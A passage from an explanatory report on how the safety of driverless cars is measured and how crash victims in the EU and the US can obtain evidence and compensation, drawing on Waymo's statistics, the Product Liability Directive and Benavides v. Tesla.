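A more serious objection is that the comparison group includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that researchers normally compare a new safety technology with existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. That study addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers. The UN and British rules compare driverless cars with competent drivers, so the 82% figure can't by itself show that a system would meet them.

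Critics can also point out that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This reply is convincing because the airbag result is similar.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, judged which reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million. The national figure for all vehicles is 3.3 per million miles, though a national average is not a fair comparison for city driving. IIHS classified the crashes independently but relied on the companies' reports.

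Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet injures fewer people per mile than the average driver on the city streets it uses. They don't cover driving in snow, and Waymo hasn't adjusted them for the time of day. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. A car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus doesn't appear in the figures unless it also crashes.

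### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. Waymo combines them because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Waymo also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at 220 million. The average has stayed the same as the fleet has grown, but it can't show that every version was as safe as the one before.

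A company can quickly detect a disastrous software update from crash counts, but will often miss a moderately bad one. Suppose it releases a new version every six weeks and its fleet drives four million miles a week. Each version would drive 24 million miles and, at Waymo's present rate, have about 16 injury crashes. A version that was 25% worse would have about 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. A version as bad as the average human driver would have about 90, and the company would notice within days.

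No software version would stay in use long enough to pass the test based on deaths. The fleet would need more than a year to drive the required 234 million miles, and by then the company would have replaced the software nine times.

The combined miles are thus better evidence about how a company develops and releases software than about the version in its cars today. The current version needs its own evidence from simulation, track tests and replays of earlier incidents. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against set criteria. Tests need to cover more than the features engineers meant to change, because retraining a network can also alter its other behaviour.

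### How a sound safety case can miss a hazard

Crash statistics are available only after the cars are on the road, so several of the laws discussed earlier require a safety case before then. A safety case starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, divides it into claims about particular hazards, and supports each one with evidence. Because it covers only the hazards that somebody thought of, it can miss one even if its logic is sound and every test result is accurate. The argument itself won't reveal the omission.

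For example, a car should sensibly pull over after a collision so that it doesn't block traffic. A safety case could show that the car detects collisions reliably, chooses a suitable place and drives there slowly. The car could do all of this with a person trapped underneath it, as happened with Cruise in 2023. The power cut in San Francisco exposed a different gap. One car can usually stop and ask for help safely, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block a city.

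Accurate measurements can be misleading too. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well by never finding any. Similarly, if one image in 500 shows a person in a driverless car's path, software that always reports a clear road is right 99.8% of the time. Under the AI Act, providers choose the metrics, the balance between them, the test data and the pass mark, so a company could truthfully report this useless figure in its file.

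Independent assessors can catch some of these faults, especially if they do more than read documents. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide possible checks into controls, which cover documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. Five of their seven checks on robustness and safety are tests, but all seven on human oversight are controls. One of these is to confirm that an operator can take over, which an assessor could test by trying it.

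A good assessor would confirm that the software in the safety case is the software in the cars, trace a sample of claims back to the raw results, and run scenarios that the company hasn't seen. To estimate how many hazards have been missed, two teams can draw up separate lists. If one team finds 80 hazards, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The teams have found 92 between them, so they have probably missed about eight. The true number may well be higher, because people who have read the same standards tend to overlook the same ones.

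No assessor can certify that a safety case lists every hazard. Monitoring after sale is therefore essential evidence, and the UN's technical regulation requires it alongside the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If incidents keep revealing hazards that the safety case left out, the authority has good reason to doubt the rest of it.

### Which duties produce proof?

A record can prove a breach if it contradicts something specific that the law or the company settled beforehand. The documentation duties differ greatly in this respect:

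| Duty | What the record can prove |
|---|---|
| Log what the system did | That the car broke a rule with numerical limits, if speed and sensor data survive |
| Record software versions | That the car was running software the authority had not approved |
| Report crashes by a deadline | That a report was late or incomplete, if there is other evidence of the crash |
| State the system's accuracy | That it performs worse than the provider promised |
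| Keep signed and dated test reports | That the company knew about a fault before the crash |
| Submit a safety case | That a particular claim in it was false |
| Reduce risks to an "acceptable" level | Very little, unless the company ignored an obvious hazard |
| Have quality and oversight procedures | That the company lacked them or did not follow them |

The last two duties mostly produce paperwork. They may still prevent crashes, because engineers who have to write down what could go wrong will sometimes notice a problem and fix it. But after a crash, a company can nearly always show that it considered the risk and had a procedure. Lawmakers could make both duties easier to enforce by requiring companies to forecast how often each failure will occur. An authority could then compare the forecasts with the logs.

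The late-braking taxi shows how much a numerical limit helps. At 54 km/h, it was going slowly enough for the EU's rule on avoiding pedestrians who cross in plain view to apply. An authority could use the speeds and images in the company's log to prove a breach without knowing why the network misclassified the pedestrian as a signpost, but it probably couldn't prove one with only the DSSAD entries and a long risk assessment.

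## Can victims obtain the evidence and hold someone liable?

The vehicle rules let an authority demand the late-braking taxi's log, but the pedestrian has to persuade a court to order the company to hand it over. She may also have to prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect broke her leg. A regulator can restrict a fleet because of a pattern of near misses, but the pedestrian can claim compensation only for her own crash.

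For vehicles that enter service from 9 December 2026, a new EU law is supposed to make it much easier for victims to obtain evidence and hold someone liable. American courts already give injured people wide access to company records, but lawsuits are slow and much of what they uncover stays confidential.

### What the Product Liability Directive gives her

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a manufacturer to compensate people whom its defective product injures, even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive replaces one from 1985 and settles an old dispute by listing software as a product. Providers of AI systems also count as manufacturers, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

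A company that builds driverless taxis only for its own fleet can be liable even if it never sells one, because the directive also covers products that a company makes for its own use. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or first use commercially after 8 December 2026. Taxis already in service by then stay under the old rules, although the preamble suggests that a software update that substantially changes a car could make it count as a new product.

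In court, the pedestrian must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A police report and a witness who saw her on the crossing should be enough. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters because a raw sensor log is nearly useless without the company's software. The company has a similar right against her, so it could ask for her phone records if it had grounds to think she was distracted.

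A company can't automatically refuse to disclose evidence because it contains trade secrets. The court has to weigh the interest in secrecy and can, for example, limit who sees the material. The Federation of German Industries warns of abusive claims and wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly, according to the lobby register of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). Secrecy is a fair concern for source code or a whole training dataset, but a competitor would learn very little from a log of the ten seconds before a crash.

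She still has the burden of proof, but the directive lets her meet it through presumptions, which the company may rebut:

| What she shows | What the court presumes | The late-braking taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The company has the sensor log and keeps it back |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | It hit a pedestrian in plain view at 54 km/h, a speed at which EU rules require it to avoid her |
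| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | Arguable, since the taxi did brake, though late |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | Causation | Braking late for pedestrians typically breaks bones |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | The log shows that the network misclassified her but not why |

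The numerical rule on pedestrians therefore helps the victim as much as it helps an authority. If she can prove the speed and the line of sight, the company has to show that its car was not defective. Where no such rule exists, she may need the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain how the AI works to use this presumption, but she still has to show that a defect is likely.

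The company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That will be hard to prove for a failure to recognise pedestrians, because engineers have studied the problem for years. The company generally can't avoid liability by arguing that a faulty update came after the sale, because it remains liable for software under its control, including safety updates it failed to supply.

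None of this helps much if the log no longer exists. The directive covers only evidence that the defendant still has, and it doesn't require the defendant to keep any. The pedestrian has three years to sue from when she should have known about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, but the taxi may overwrite its log long before that period ends. If the overwriting was lawful, the presumption for withheld evidence probably doesn't apply.

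Data protection law offers her a partial remedy. Camera footage in which she is recognisable is her personal data, so she can request a copy without suing, and the company generally has a month to answer. She can also ask it to keep footage that she needs for a legal claim. Her lawyer should make both requests in the first week. These rights cover footage of her more clearly than they cover the car's braking commands.

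### Which countries have adopted it?

At least four of the 27 member states had written the directive into national law by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October. There may be more, because Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to finish in the autumn. Austria will almost certainly miss the 9 December deadline, since its government had not sent parliament a bill by the 4th, Januschewsky reports.

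Victims are worse off when a country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. A pedestrian injured in Madrid couldn't use the disclosure rule against a carmaker until Spain passed a law implementing it. Spanish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay, but that would take a second lawsuit.

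Even the states that are on time will differ. According to Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, so a Danish judge could ask for a readable timeline of the crash. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented, and doesn't allow courts to enforce them with fines or bailiffs. A Finnish company that refused would still face a presumption that the product was defective, which may well matter more to it than a fine. Finland is stricter on manufacturers in one respect, because it doesn't accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

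### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law for victims, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the directive unnecessary.

The proposal covered fault-based claims, in which the victim has to show that somebody was careless. It would have let courts order companies that provide or use high-risk AI to disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a company had breached certain duties of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

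The withdrawal matters fairly little to someone hit by a defective driverless car, because the Product Liability Directive gives them similar tools against the manufacturer. It matters more when the fault lies with a company that only uses the machine. Suppose a taxi operator sends out a car in good working order in snowy conditions that its manual rules out, and it skids into a cyclist. The car may not be defective, so the cyclist has to prove under national law that the operator was careless, without a special EU right to see the operator's dispatch records.

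Some harms also fall outside the Product Liability Directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so it does not help a wheelchair user whom driverless taxis repeatedly fail to pick up. It also excludes property used only for work. If the parked van that the late-braking taxi hit belonged to a plumber who used it only for work, the plumber would need another legal basis for a claim.

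### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented American case concerns driver assistance. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The two had been standing beside the SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

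McGee settled separately. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that it had let people use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Tesla also pointed out that he had accepted responsibility from the first day.

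Tesla also said it could not find the detailed record the car made at the time of the collision. A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found traces showing that the car had sent the record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the system had detected the SUV and a person beside it without warning McGee.

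Tesla's explanation may be true, since large companies lose track of their own data. But the plaintiffs could challenge that explanation only because they had the car's computer and could pay an expert to take it apart. A family with a smaller claim would probably have had to accept Tesla's answer that there was nothing to find.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total was about $243 million. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing data contributed to the punitive award.

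Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal still appears to be pending, more than seven years after the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, objects on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars. That objection would also rule out ordinary liability claims that the law allows. Federal law sets minimum standards for cars but expressly preserves such claims against companies that meet them, and juries have long decided whether a lawful design was safe enough.

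Tesla's allies have a better case on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appeal, says the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones. The result may depend on which figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

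### What the verdict means for cars without a driver

The case shows that a company can be liable for its driver-assistance system even when the driver admits fault. The jury could treat McGee's distraction as something Tesla should have expected, which fits the research on drivers who supervise these systems. But this was one jury applying one state's law, and the appeal may change the result.

The verdict doesn't establish how well a driverless car must drive, because the jurors judged how Tesla let a human use its system. With no human driver, a court would have to choose what to compare the software with, such as a competent human driver, an average one or the best rival system. It also couldn't assign two-thirds of the blame to the person behind the wheel, though the company could still blame the pedestrian or another motorist. In the 2023 Cruise crash, for example, a human driver hit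 the pedestrian first.

In Europe, the Product Liability Directive would already have required Tesla to pay all the compensatory damages in Benavides and then try to recover part of them from McGee. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if a third party also caused the harm. But the sums would have been far smaller, because European courts award much less for pain and suffering and very rarely award punitive damages against a company.

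### One pedestrian in two cities

Suppose the late-braking taxi entered service after 8 December 2026 and hits the pedestrian in Munich. Her easiest claim is under German traffic law, not the directive. That law makes the keeper of a vehicle, here the taxi company, liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even if no one was careless. The limit for driverless operation is €10 million per accident. She can claim directly from the company's motor insurer, and she has to prove little more than that the taxi hit her and what losses she suffered. If she stepped out without looking, she may get less.

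The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. It takes over her rights under the directive, including the right to disclosure, and is better placed than she is to find out why the taxi braked late, because it has lawyers, engineers and probably other claims involving the same type of car. But if the insurer and the manufacturer settle, or the same company builds and runs the taxi and carries most of the risk itself, she may be paid quickly without anyone ever asking for the log or examining the cause of the crash.

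In San Francisco, she would normally sue the company for negligence and for selling or using a defective product. Before suing, her lawyer would send a letter demanding that the company preserve the data. California's permit rules require it to keep the crash recording for three years, longer than the two years she generally has to sue. Once the case is under way, she can demand documents, question engineers under oath and obtain records from outside companies such as a software supplier. Many American lawyers take injury cases for a share of the award, so she may not have to pay in advance.

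| | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The taxi company's motor insurer, which may recover from the manufacturer | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment |
| What she must prove | That the taxi injured her | Carelessness or a defect |
| What she can get before suing | Footage of herself | Little, though she can demand that the company preserve its data |
| What she can get in court | Relevant evidence held by the defendant | Documents, data and sworn testimony, including from others |
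| If the company withholds evidence | A presumed defect, in a claim under the directive | Penalties, which can include losing the case |

American judges are reluctant to impose the heaviest of those penalties. In another Florida lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the family of a 19-year-old woman asked for sanctions that would end the case in its favour. It alleged that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on the car's underside, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The German pedestrian has a simpler path to compensation than the American one, who has much stronger tools for finding out what the company knew.

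### Can lawsuits make up for weak regulation?

Supporters of liability argue that it works even where regulators have few staff and no approval file. Benavides is good evidence for this. Private lawyers proved the existence of data that the company had said it could not find, and the verdict exceeds NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations. Liability also applies to dangers that no rule covers, and it gives a company a financial reason to fix them before anyone is hurt.

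The General Motors ignition-switch scandal also partly supports the argument. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, an engineer working for her parents' lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that the company had changed the part without changing its number. NHTSA had received complaints about these cars without opening a defect investigation. But General Motors settled the case confidentially in 2013 and began its recall only in February 2014, so other people kept driving with the switch.

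That delay is the main objection to relying on lawsuits. A company facing damaging evidence can usually offer enough money to avoid a trial, and an injured person with medical bills would be unwise to refuse just to help others. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In April 2024, just as the trial was due to start, Tesla settled a case over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car had been on Autopilot, and kept the amount confidential. But Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. If it had accepted, the public might never have learned about the deleted crash record.

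Even without a settlement, judges commonly issue protective orders that forbid the parties to share documents from the other side. Companies have legitimate reasons to ask for them, since a claimant's lawyer may be careless or may also represent a competitor's supplier. But an order meant to protect trade secrets can also cover evidence of a danger that is still on the road. Florida law forbids courts to conceal public hazards this way, but many states have no such rule.

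The Product Liability Directive requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission to put them in an open database. Covington expects this to encourage further lawsuits. But cases that settle or end in a lower court, which are likely to be the great majority, don't have to be included.

Liability is a good way to compensate victims and sometimes an excellent way to uncover what a company knew, but it's too slow and selective to replace regulation. A jury decided Benavides more than six years after the crash. A robotaxi company that updates its software every six weeks would have replaced it about 50 times in that period. Nobody sues over a near miss, and few lawyers would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on experts to prove a defect if the only injury was a sprained wrist.

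The two systems would work better if evidence could pass between them. In 2016 NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements always allow the parties to give the agency information about vehicle safety. A company could still keep its trade secrets from competitors and the settlement amount from the press, but the regulator could see the log. The recommendation isn't binding, but legislators could make it so at almost no cost, and the EU could add the same rule when it reviews the directive in 2030.
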